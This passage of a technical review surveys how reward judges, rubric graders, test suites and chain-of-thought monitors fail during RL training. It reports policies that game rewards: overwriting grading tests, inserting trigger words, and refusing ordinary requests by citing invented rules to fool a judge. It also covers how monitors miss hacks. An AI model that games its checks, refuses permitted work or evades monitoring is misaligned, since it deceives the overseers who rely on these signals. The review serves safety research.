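Checking answers against an independent solution also limits the FPR. The judge approves a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so its FPR can't exceed its own error rate on the questions that the policy got wrong. Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of these problems when it works alone, so its FPR should be at most about 7%. The judge that was merely told to solve the problem had an FPR of 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so it can't have been checking answers against an independent solution.

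Zhou concludes that independence explains the difference, but the two prompts differ in other ways too. The standard judge's output format put the score before the explanation. If the first prompt kept that format, the judge had no room to work out a solution before scoring. The second prompt also replaced the judge's discretion with a mechanical match. Whichever change mattered most, the result held on the full test set in a version where the judge never saw the policy's answer. That version's FPR was 1.2% before training and 1.0% after, and it accepted 97% of correct answers.

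Zhou also used this blind version as the reward. It approved none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, which prevented the policy from learning to persuade the judge, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat.

Answering first can't help a judge that is unable to solve the task. Zhou tested this without any training on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, a judge chose the one it judged best, and hidden unit tests checked whether that program worked. Qwen3-8B overstated the pass rate of its choices by 38 points, and answering first reduced this to 23 points. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, answering first increased the overstatement from 59 to 64 points because most of the solutions it used for comparison were wrong.

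The ceiling is also less reassuring when a judge and a policy tend to make the same mistakes, since matching errors count as approvals. The method works only when a program can match the answer exactly, which rules out essays and medical advice.

A judge can write a critique of an open-ended response before giving its verdict, but the critique isn't independent of the response. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions with judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Judges that wrote the critique after the verdict produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, although many of the differences were small. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict.

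### Rubric graders and the exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues studied open-ended questions of this kind, using rubrics of weighted criteria such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X." A grader marks each criterion met or unmet, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in medicine and science, using a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) for one pair of runs and a strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B) for the other.

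Before training, the weak grader agreed with the majority of the three-model reference panel on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science. The strong grader agreed on 92% in both. Mahmoud and colleagues list "false-positive rates" in medicine and science of 10.3% and 19.8% for the weak grader and 4.8% and 5.5% for the strong one, but these are shares of all criteria, not just unmet ones. The panel credited the untrained policy with roughly 30% of the rubric. If that means about 70% of the criteria were unmet, the false-positive rates were nearer 15% and 28% for the weak grader and 7% and 8% for the strong one.

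During training, Mahmoud and colleagues tracked what they call the exploitation rate, the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. An invented rubric with five criteria illustrates the calculation over one interval of 25 iterations.

| Criterion | Weight | Grader, 25 iterations ago | Grader, now | Panel members who accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Not met | Met | 3 |
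| B | 4 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| C | 1 | Not met | Met | 1 |
| D | 5 | Met | Met | 3 |
| E | 2 | Not met | Not met | 0 |

The reward has risen from 5/17 to 15/17. The new credits are A, B and C, with a total weight of 10. The panel unanimously rejects only B, so the exploitation rate is 4/10, or 40%. If a majority were enough to reject a credit, C would also count as incorrect and the rate would be 50%.

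A weighted FPR, unlike this wrong share, would divide the wrongly credited weight by the total weight of everything the panel unanimously rejects, credited or not. That gives 4 out of 6 (B and E), or 67%.

| Training grader | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

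The first reading comes after very little training, so the 39% and 63% probably consist mostly of mistakes the weak grader would have made anyway. The later rise is harder to interpret, because correct new credits probably became scarcer too. In the weak-grader medical run, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The grader's own reward kept rising after the panel's had stopped, so wrong credits did accumulate, but the exploitation rate alone doesn't show how much the FPR rose.

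An outside benchmark supports the claim that the weak grader eventually did harm. HealthBench tests medical conversations against rubrics written by physicians, and a different model, GPT-4.1, graded the responses. The weak-grader policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say the policy lost a quarter of its gain, but the scores they report show a loss of about a fifth. The strong-grader policy peaked at 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

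Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in exploitation under the weak grader, so the problem isn't confined to the smallest policy. However, Mahmoud and colleagues' computing budget allowed only one run of each configuration, and Zhou's Gemma results suggest that repeat runs could give quite different results.

They also sorted 53,447 incorrect credits by type of grader error. In 36% of cases, the grader accepted part of a compound requirement, such as two of three required items. In 35%, it credited something the response only implied or left unsupported. The other 29% were loose matches, where the response mentioned a related idea or the right general topic but not the specific claim.

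The mix hardly changed during training and was nearly the same for both graders, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors. The policies seem to have triggered existing weaknesses more often, without finding new kinds. If that is right, a team can learn a lot about later failures by reading the false positives from its first checkpoint. However, the categories are broad, and models from the GPT-5.4 family wrote and sorted the descriptions, so a change within a category could have gone unnoticed.

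### When the rubric leaves something out

A grader can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse response. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-model panel compare responses from the untrained policy with those from the policy trained under the strong medical grader. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't.

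| Average score without the rubric (1 to 7) | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewards a response for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a particular style, while less than 9% rewards it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easy to list facts a good answer should contain, but impossible to list every false or irrelevant thing a bad answer might add. The policy's responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the number of false claims rose with the total number of claims.

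In such a case, the grader's verdict on every criterion may be correct while the overall reward is misleading. An FPR measured criterion by criterion won't detect this. Detecting it requires a second reference label, for which someone who hasn't seen the rubric judges whether the whole response is good.

The strong-grader policy's official HealthBench score improved, but when the panel judged responses to HealthBench questions without the rubrics, the overall score fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41. The official score didn't reveal the problem because HealthBench is also built from rubrics, and 76% of its weight rewards responses for including something.

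The preference for the untrained policy depends partly on the prompt Mahmoud and colleagues used, which told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score conciseness separately. Human experts had checked the panel's verdicts on individual criteria, but not these overall preferences. A stronger grader reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

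### Reasoning judges and a deceived reference

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason before scoring provide better rewards. They used GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader in the rubric study, as a "gold-standard" judge of general instruction-following, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. The non-reasoning judges learned to output only a score, while the reasoning judges also learned from its written reasoning. Each Qwen3 judge then supplied the reward for training three policies with GRPO.

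The policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended with nearly perfect scores from their own judges and poor scores from the gold-standard judge. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the decline in gold-standard scores but didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard scores rose too, slowly at first and then steeply from somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps. Based on the curves alone, reasoning judges seemed to have solved the problem of policies scoring well only with the judge that trained them.

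A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as a short essay on good habits. Its responses cited an invented rule against the task and added a note praising the refusal. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses by hand, and all of them used this strategy. The gold-standard judge accepted it even after the researchers rewrote the judge's prompt several times to warn against it.

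The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. Arena-Hard is a benchmark on which a model judge compares a policy's responses with a baseline model's. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing, but it scored 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts.

If a team had used the gold-standard judge for its reference labels here, the measured FPR would have been low, because both judges approved the same bad responses. People had to read responses to find the failure, and reading a few dozen would have been enough.

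Which of the two kinds of failure occurred depended on whether the judge had learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without it, the resulting policies fooled only their own judges. They conclude that learning from the reasoning makes a judge more effective. Alternatively, the small judge may inherit the large one's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so the same trick fools both. That can't be the whole explanation, since the trick also fooled GPT-4.1.

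These results also suggest that the strong grader's flat exploitation rate could still rise with more training. The rate stayed flat with GPT-OSS-120B as a rubric grader, but those runs lasted fewer than 500 iterations and included a small penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps without such a penalty, using judges that scored whole responses. The step counts aren't directly comparable because the batch sizes differ.

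### Why benchmark accuracy predicts so little

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the gold-standard judge on a fixed set of 738 examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, scaled so that 100 is perfect.

| Training judge | Agreement on the fixed set | Gold-standard score of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
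| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level through deceptive responses |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, trained without it | 85.1 | Never became high |
| Qwen3-14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Fell as the training reward rose |
| Qwen3-14B, non-reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Showed a similar pattern of reward hacking |

The two 4B judges differ by less than one point in agreement, yet the policies trained against them turned out very differently. Policies trained against the judge with the highest agreement in the table still hacked the reward.

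A benchmark averages a judge's errors over responses from models that never trained against that judge. Suppose the judge accepts every response that contains a fake rule, but only one benchmark response in a thousand contains one. This weakness lowers the judge's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. During training, however, the policy needs to produce a fake rule only a few times before the reward makes it common, and eventually nearly every response may contain one.

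Wang's results show the same thing with a true FPR. Three judges started at 27% or 28% on the small policy's answers and finished at 76%, 86% and 89%.

A low error rate on outputs from the run itself does not guarantee a good reward. Zhang and colleagues collected responses during training and labelled them by a majority vote of three stronger models. Judges that gave their verdict first approved more of both the good and the bad responses than judges that wrote a critique first. Their FPR was therefore higher, but they generally produced better policies. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings from 0 to 10 were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings examined but led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produce fewer ties, and a group of responses that all receive the same reward gives GRPO no training signal. One weakness of this evidence is that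 GPT-OSS-120B both helped to label the responses and graded the final policies.

Static tests can still separate judges that differ a lot. Before training, the rubric study's weak and strong graders differed by 9 to 16 points in agreement with the panel, and the weaker one turned out worse. Wang compared judges by their AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Across 12 pairings of judge and policy, a higher AUC before training was associated with a smaller eventual rise in the FPR, after adjusting for the starting FPR (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). But two judges with AUCs of about 0.70 on the larger policy's answers ended with FPRs of 91% and 99%.

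Wang also looked for a better predictor among eight other measurements taken before training. The best had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the eventual damage, compared with 0.76 for AUC, in the eight pairings used to choose it. Wang then tested the prediction rule, without changing it further, on three new judges. The results were inconclusive and gave no reason to prefer the new measure to AUC.

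## Measuring answer checkers and test suites during training

Answer checkers and test suites normally return the same verdict for the same output, so a change in their false-positive rate during training comes from the policy. The size of the change varies widely between experiments. In one experiment, an arithmetic checker's false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps. In another, the share of a test suite's approvals that were wrong stayed level for 800 steps.

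### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

In their planted-error runs, Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with DAPO for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. At each step, the policy generated four answers to each of 64 new questions. An exact checker labelled all 256 answers, so measuring the true FPR required no extra sampling. Batches of training outputs could be safely compared here because the same generator produced all the questions and no question appeared twice.

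The estimates are less precise late in a successful run because fewer answers are wrong. At the start, about 205 of the 256 answers are wrong, so an FPR of 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. At 90% accuracy, only about 26 are wrong, and the standard error is about 10 percentage points.

The table gives each policy's accuracy on 500 fresh questions after training.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
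|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approves a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Approves any answer within 10% of the true one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approves any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
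| Approves any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo still finished 6 to 13 points lower at the 50% error rates. Systematic rejections also delayed learning, but the policy could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

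The tolerance fault caused a plateau. Once the FPR was close to 1, the checker approved almost every answer, which left DAPO almost no differences in reward to learn from.

Some faults are hard for a policy to exploit. When the checker approved any output whose length fell within a set range, the FPR usually stayed below 0.3 and the fault only delayed training. The FPR rose to about 0.5 in some runs, mostly with wide ranges. A range near 300 was also easier to exploit, probably because outputs settled at about that length even in fault-free training.

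### Why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects

The policies changed their answers in ways beyond adding the trigger word. When the trigger was "Certainly", they opened with it and then mostly reasoned correctly. When it was "python", they wrote code that was never run and made up its output. One such answer to the sum above was −33.054 instead of 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage:

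C(t) = average of A*(y) over all outputs y that contain trigger t

Here A*(y) is the advantage that output y would receive from an exact checker. The advantage is the output's reward minus the average reward for that question, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose one of four answers to a question is correct. The correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the trigger appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer, C is 0.58. If it appears only in wrong answers, C is −0.58.

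The sign matters because the faulty checker always rewards an answer that contains the trigger, while an ordinary answer has only about a 20% chance of reward early in training. The policy therefore moves toward whatever style of answer usually accompanies the trigger. Accuracy rises until the checker approves everything if that style usually produces correct answers, and collapses if it usually produces wrong ones.

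To test this, Egashira and colleagues took three-word phrases from 10,240 outputs of untrained OLMo and trained a separate policy with each of about 60 phrases as the trigger. These are four of the results.

| Trigger | Share of untrained outputs containing it | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
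| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two triggers have almost the same conditional advantage, but only the common one caused a collapse. A rare trigger that accompanies wrong answers may disappear as the policy learns the task, before the policy has earned much reward from it. Gupta and Joshi say that the loss of accuracy follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. These examples don't fit that rule, because the product is positive for the two triggers that caused a plateau and negative for both the harmless trigger and the one that caused the collapse. Each phrase also had only one training run, and a time limit stopped 18 runs early.

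Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the same fault had an FPR of zero and the policy learned normally. When the trigger worked only 80% of the time, the base models no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% they stopped using it.

Conditional advantage doesn't explain why the one-sided tolerance did worse than the symmetric one, despite its lower initial FPR. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided tolerance pushed the policy toward overestimating or underestimating. Suppose the true answer is 100 and the policy's estimates fall within 5 of its target. If the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, aiming for 100 always earns the reward. If it accepts only 100 to 110, it accepts fewer wrong answers, but aiming for 100 earns the reward only about half the time, while aiming for 105 always does. Training would therefore push the policy to overestimate.

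### Random errors and Youden's J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled what GRPO does when a checker's errors are random. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, the basic form of their equation is:

change in p per step = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The other factors are positive, so the sign of J determines whether the policy improves. To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the test results at random. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, and accuracy before training was 12.8%.

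| J | FPR | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning continued whenever J was positive. Rad and colleagues predict that noisy runs eventually reach the same accuracy as clean ones, but their runs were too short to confirm this. They also trained without a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. With such a penalty, they predict from their theory that training settles at an accuracy that depends on J, so even random errors would lower the final accuracy.

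At a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The σ term in the equation can explain this. At 12.8% accuracy, the checker with no false positives approves 4% of programs, so σ is 0.19 and J ÷ σ is 1.6. The checker with no false negatives has a 70% FPR and approves 74% of programs, so σ is 0.44 and J ÷ σ is 0.7. Rad and colleagues instead link the gap to convergence rates late in training, but by their formulas those rates favour the checker with no false negatives.

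A positive J does not guarantee learning when the checker's errors are systematic. The checker in the "python" runs approved every correct answer, so its J was 1 minus its FPR and could never be negative, yet accuracy fell almost to zero. The equation assumes that the checker is equally likely to approve any wrong output. This assumption fails when the policy can learn to produce errors that the checker always approves.

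### A real test suite with gaps

Egashira and colleagues' triggers worked on every question, whereas a gap in a real test suite often affects only one task. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang measured how such gaps affect training. MBPP has about three tests per task, and its extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks in two sets of five 400-step runs, using the original tests as the reward in one set and only the extra tests in the other. Zhang registered the main comparison and its decision rule in advance, then repeated the experiment with two other small models.

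The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the stricter tests, but training on the stricter tests improved accuracy on new tasks by only 0.20 points more (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). This met the registered criterion, which allowed a loss of up to 1.5 points. However, accuracy on new tasks rose by less than 3 points in both sets of runs, so there was little improvement that the leaky original tests could have reduced.

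Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs that earned reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. Weighted by how often each occurred, 47.57% were wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). The rest failed because of defective extra tests, invalid inputs, differences in convention or time limits. Corrections to the classification rules had lowered the share of wrong programs from an initial 69%. The share was 45% and 63% in the other two models, although the 63% figure was checked least thoroughly.

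The FPR implied by these results depends on which outputs count as wrong. About 59% of the first model's training outputs passed the original tests and 50% passed both suites, so 9% passed only the original tests. If failing either suite counts as wrong, 50% of outputs were wrong and the FPR is 9/50, or about 18%. If only the verified errors and the outputs that failed the original tests count as wrong, the FPR is about 9%.

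Gupta and Joshi's survey misstates one of Zhang's measurements. It says the original tests accept 15.3% of the samples that fail the extended tests, which would be a false-positive rate (FPR). By Zhang's definition, 15.3% of the samples that pass the original tests fail the extended tests, so the figure is the share of approvals that are wrong.

Zhang's evidence that false positives did not grow is also based on the share of approvals that were wrong, which went from 14.5% to 15.2% over the 400 steps. New 800-step runs with the other two models showed no growth either, though the test would probably have missed a four-point rise in one of them. However, the FPR can rise without this share rising if accuracy also improves, as in the first table of checkpoints.

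The false-positive rate probably rose in the 800-step runs, because the share of correct programs rose steadily while the wrong share of approvals stayed flat. This rise doesn't necessarily mean that the policy learned to exploit the tests. In the 400-step runs, the wrong share of approvals did not grow within individual tasks. The rise may be a composition effect, in which the policy fixed its mistakes on well-tested tasks and a larger share of the remaining mistakes were on tasks whose tests miss errors.

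Training did reward these errors. In about 12% of groups with at least one approved program, every approved program failed the extra tests, so only failing programs received positive advantage. But the policy had few chances to learn from each gap in the tests. The published counts imply about 32,000 outputs over the five runs, in groups of eight, so each task came up only about three times per run. By contrast, the policies in the arithmetic experiment had produced 12,800 outputs by step 50, and the same fault applied to every output.

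### Separating inherited errors from learned ones

To find out where the errors came from, Zhang sampled programs from the untrained models for 11 groups of persistent errors. In 9 of the 11 groups, the characteristic wrong result was at least as common before training as after it among programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang concludes that the tests selected for mistakes the models already made, and that training did not teach new ones.

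A useful test must measure both whether an error existed before training and how its frequency changed during training. Untrained OLMo already used "reason step by" in 12.8% of its outputs, but rewarding the phrase still ruined the policy.

A team can begin by sampling many outputs from the untrained policy, using the same prompts and settings as in training. Larger samples can reveal rarer errors. An error that occurs once in 1,000 outputs has a 1.6% chance of appearing in a sample of 16 and a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of 3,000. The team then labels the outputs, finds the wrong ones that the checker approved, and defines each kind of error by something concrete, such as a wrong result on a particular input. It should settle these definitions before looking at later checkpoints.

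At each checkpoint, the team measures how often each error appears among all outputs to the same prompts. An invented example shows three possible results.

| Error the checker approves | Untrained policy | Step 200 | Step 400 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores empty lists | 2.0% | 2.1% | 1.9% | Inherited and unchanged |
| Returns a common default value | 2.0% | 15% | 60% | Inherited and amplified by training |
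| Detects the test and returns its answer | 0 of 3,000 | 0.5% | 20% | New, or very rare before training |

Error frequencies are comparable across checkpoints only if they have the same denominator. The characteristic errors Zhang describes were a smaller share of all outputs from the untrained models than of the approved errors from the trained ones. Comparing those two shares would have made it seem that training had increased the frequency of these errors.

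Finding no instances of an error in 3,000 samples doesn't prove that the error is new, because its true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. A run with 256 outputs per step produces 128,000 outputs in 500 steps, so a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 outputs would appear about 13 times even without any reinforcement, which may be enough for training to amplify it. The frequency curve is therefore more useful in practice than the distinction between new and rare errors.

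Training a second policy with a more accurate checker can help identify why an error becomes more common. If the error increases only under the original checker, that checker's reward is the likely cause. If it increases equally under both, something else in training is responsible. The team should also track errors that first appear late in training, since a list based on the untrained policy can't include them.

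### What teams can check before training

Samples drawn before training can show which tasks have tests that are likely to pass incorrect programs. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed extra tests. This share predicted which tasks would produce false positives during training (rank correlation 0.80). On tasks where any of these sampled programs failed the extra tests, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training also failed them, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would have removed about half of the false positives.

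The audit missed many smaller gaps. Outputs from training revealed leaks in 74 more tasks that had seemed clean. The problem is worst on hard tasks, where few samples pass. If only four pass and none is a false positive, the true share of passing programs that are wrong could still be as high as 60%. The audit also depends on a stronger set of tests and can find only the errors that the untrained model makes. It can't predict how much harm wrong programs will do, though it does predict where they will earn reward.

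Verifier fuzzing deliberately generates wrong outputs, as Ray did, so it can find errors that the untrained model rarely makes. Ray also added fixes to the faulty checkers one at a time to see which mattered. For maths, requiring an explicit final-answer marker reduced the false-positive rate from 83% to 23%, and adding a tighter numerical tolerance reduced it to zero. For code, the rate fell from 55% to 26% when the checker stopped accepting printed text as a result, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero.

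These rates depend on which wrong outputs the team generates. Adding examples of one mistake can raise or lower the FPR without any change in the checker, and an FPR of zero applies only to the mistakes tested. Ray showed that rewards can lead simple search and learning procedures to these faults. In 94 of 100 maths trials, a search found one within two attempts. But the search chose from a fixed set of prepared outputs, so this doesn't show how soon a language model would find the same fault.

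When fuzzing finds an error, the team can check the untrained policy's outputs for it. Its frequency and conditional advantage there give some idea of whether training will amplify it. Errors that are common and usually accompany wrong answers deserve attention first. An error that the policy never produces, as with "python" in the instruction-tuned model, may do no harm in that run but could still affect another model.

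Checks for agents must cover everything an action changes, not just the requested result. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) reports tests in which researchers made unwanted changes and ran the two benchmarks' own checkers. The checkers for some task templates ignored side effects. Each fault recurs in every task built from the template, so a policy has more chances to learn to exploit it than it would with a gap in one MBPP task. The researchers didn't train a policy on these tasks, so nobody knows how often one would exploit the faults.

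*SimHack* (2026) describes a simulator that predicts when hacking will begin. For each prompt, it simulates how the chances of a correct output, a hack or something else change during training. The simulator learns these changes from a few completed runs and applies them to new training settings. A team could use it to choose settings for later runs, but first needs reference runs in which it can recognise the hacks.

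### Differences between seeds and models

Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiments with three seeds and found the same plateaus and collapses, though the final accuracies differed somewhat. They also saw the same patterns in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Results can vary much more when a policy has to discover an error it rarely makes at first. Gupta and Joshi summarise a study by Li and colleagues in which 5 of 10 runs against a model judge collapsed on maths problems, and 88% of the false positives were empty outputs.

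If half of all runs collapse, the chance of seeing no collapse is 50% with one run and about 3% with five.

How readily a policy learns to hack its tests also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which policies could overwrite the tests that graded them. Only two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. When the researchers first trained six models on examples of which 1.2% were hacks, two Qwen models began hacking within 100 steps, while the other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, hacked little or not at all.

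Resistance to hacking doesn't imply resistance to random errors. Lv and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500, close to the 76% it reached with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped. J was still 0.4 at that level, where Rad and colleagues' equation predicts only slower learning.

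Published studies provide little evidence about how common such differences are. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and several important results came from a single seed or a single pairing of policy and judge.

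## Measuring chain-of-thought monitors during training

A chain-of-thought monitor (usually another language model) is harder to track than a judge because training can change both how many hacks there are to catch and how many the monitor misses. The monitor can stop catching hacks while its accuracy stays almost constant.

### What the monitor reads and how hacks get their labels

In a typical experiment, the monitor receives the prompt and the chain of thought but not the final output, so that the test measures what the reasoning reveals. A monitor in real use would often have the output too and might catch more, but it might also have less of the reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) could give their monitor only a summary of the Claude 4.5 models' reasoning, because Anthropic's interface returns nothing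 more.

The label comes from the output, so the wording of the reasoning can't influence it. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) showed a policy two tests for each programming task and kept a third hidden. A program that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden one counted as a hack. (The monitor that missed 98.6% of hacks comes from *Monitorability Is Trainable*, by the same lead authors.) *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* uses a more general rule. Each task has a true reward and a faulty one, and an output is a hack if it scores higher on the faulty reward than on the true one.

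Such labels don't record intent. A program with an honest bug can pass two tests and fail a third, which gets it labeled a hack. Policies that Anwar and colleagues trained on all three tests still "hacked" 7% of the time. A monitor can't find signs of cheating in honest reasoning, so these cases limit the recall it can reach, and that limit falls as deliberate hacks become rarer. The labels can also miss deliberate cheating. In the misspecified-reward study, a program counts as a hack if it passes some but not all of its ten tests. If a policy sets out to write a faulty program and fails every test, the program is labeled "not a hack", and a monitor that correctly flagged the plan is counted as raising a false alarm.

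### Why recall needs the other two rates

Suppose a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 5% throughout training. A team labels 1,000 runs from an early checkpoint and 1,000 from a later one.

| Invented example | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked runs | 500 | 50 |
| Recall | 90% | 20% |
| Hacks flagged | 450 | 10 |
| Hacks missed | 50 | 40 |
| False alarms | 25 | 47.5 |
| All flags | 475 | 57.5 |
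| Accuracy | 92.5% | 91.3% |

A team that logged only accuracy and flags would conclude that hacking had fallen by almost 90% and that the monitor worked as well as before. It would be right about the hacking. But 40 of the 50 remaining hacks pass, so the share of hacks that the monitor misses has risen from 10% to 80%. (Monitoring papers call this share the false-negative rate; it corresponds to a judge's false-positive rate, because a missed hack is an approval.)

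Accuracy hides the change because it is a weighted average:

accuracy = hack rate × recall + (1 − hack rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

At the later checkpoint, recall has only 5% of the weight in the score, so a monitor that never flagged anything would score 95%, higher than the real monitor's score.

Correcting the later flag rate of 5.75% with the early calibration doesn't help either, because the Rogan–Gladen formula then gives a hack rate of (5.75% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 0.9%, or 9 hacked runs instead of 50.

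Recall is also incomplete on its own, since a monitor that flags every run has a recall of 100%. The hack rate is needed to work out how many hacks the monitor misses. In the example, the number of missed hacks fell from 50 to 40 while the monitor was failing, because the policy hacked less. With 50 labelled hacks, the 95% Wilson interval for a recall of 20% is 11% to 33%, so even 1,000 labelled runs give only a rough estimate of recall when the hack rate is low.

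### Combined scores and their limits

Many studies summarise a monitor with g-mean², the square of a geometric mean:

g-mean² = recall × specificity

G-mean² is recall times specificity, where specificity is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. In the example, it falls from 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86 to 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, so the drop in recall is visible in g-mean² even though it wasn't in accuracy. G-mean² doesn't depend on the hack rate, so it is suitable for comparing checkpoints but can't be used to estimate how many hacks pass. It also doesn't distinguish missed hacks from false alarms, since a score of 0.45 could mean 90% recall with 50% false alarms or 50% recall with 10%. The score is undefined for a checkpoint that produces no hacks, because recall can't be calculated.

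Researchers can run intervention-based tests without waiting for hacks to occur. They run the same tasks with and without a change to the input, such as a hint about the answer, and check whether the monitor can detect from the reasoning that the change influenced the result. The misspecified-reward study changes the reward instead of the input, comparing a policy trained on the faulty reward with a control trained on the true one.

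Some hacks would have happened without the intervention. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI propose correcting a monitor's recall for this by dividing it by R, the share of hacks attributable to the intervention, and capping the result at 100%. If 60% of outputs are hacks with the intervention and 15% are hacks without it, R is (60 − 15) ÷ 60 = 75%. A monitor that flags 45% of the hacks then has a corrected recall of 45% ÷ 75% = 60%.

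Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that this figure is only an upper bound on the share of intervention-caused hacks that the monitor catches. Take 100 hacks, 75 of them caused by the intervention, and 45 flags. If all 45 flags fall on the 75, the monitor caught 60% of them. If 25 flags fall on the hacks that would have happened anyway, it caught only 20 of the 75, or 27%. The general lower bound is:

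(observed recall + R − 1) ÷ R, or zero if that is negative

The two bounds are equal when the control never produces the outcome. Otherwise, more samples won't necessarily close the gap, because nobody can observe the same run both with and without the intervention. Fu and colleagues note that Guan's team published equivalent bounds in October 2026.

For the multiplied version of the score, Guan and colleagues multiply the corrected recall by a further term, the geometric mean of the specificities with and without the intervention. Two studies that both report "g-mean²" may therefore have calculated different quantities.

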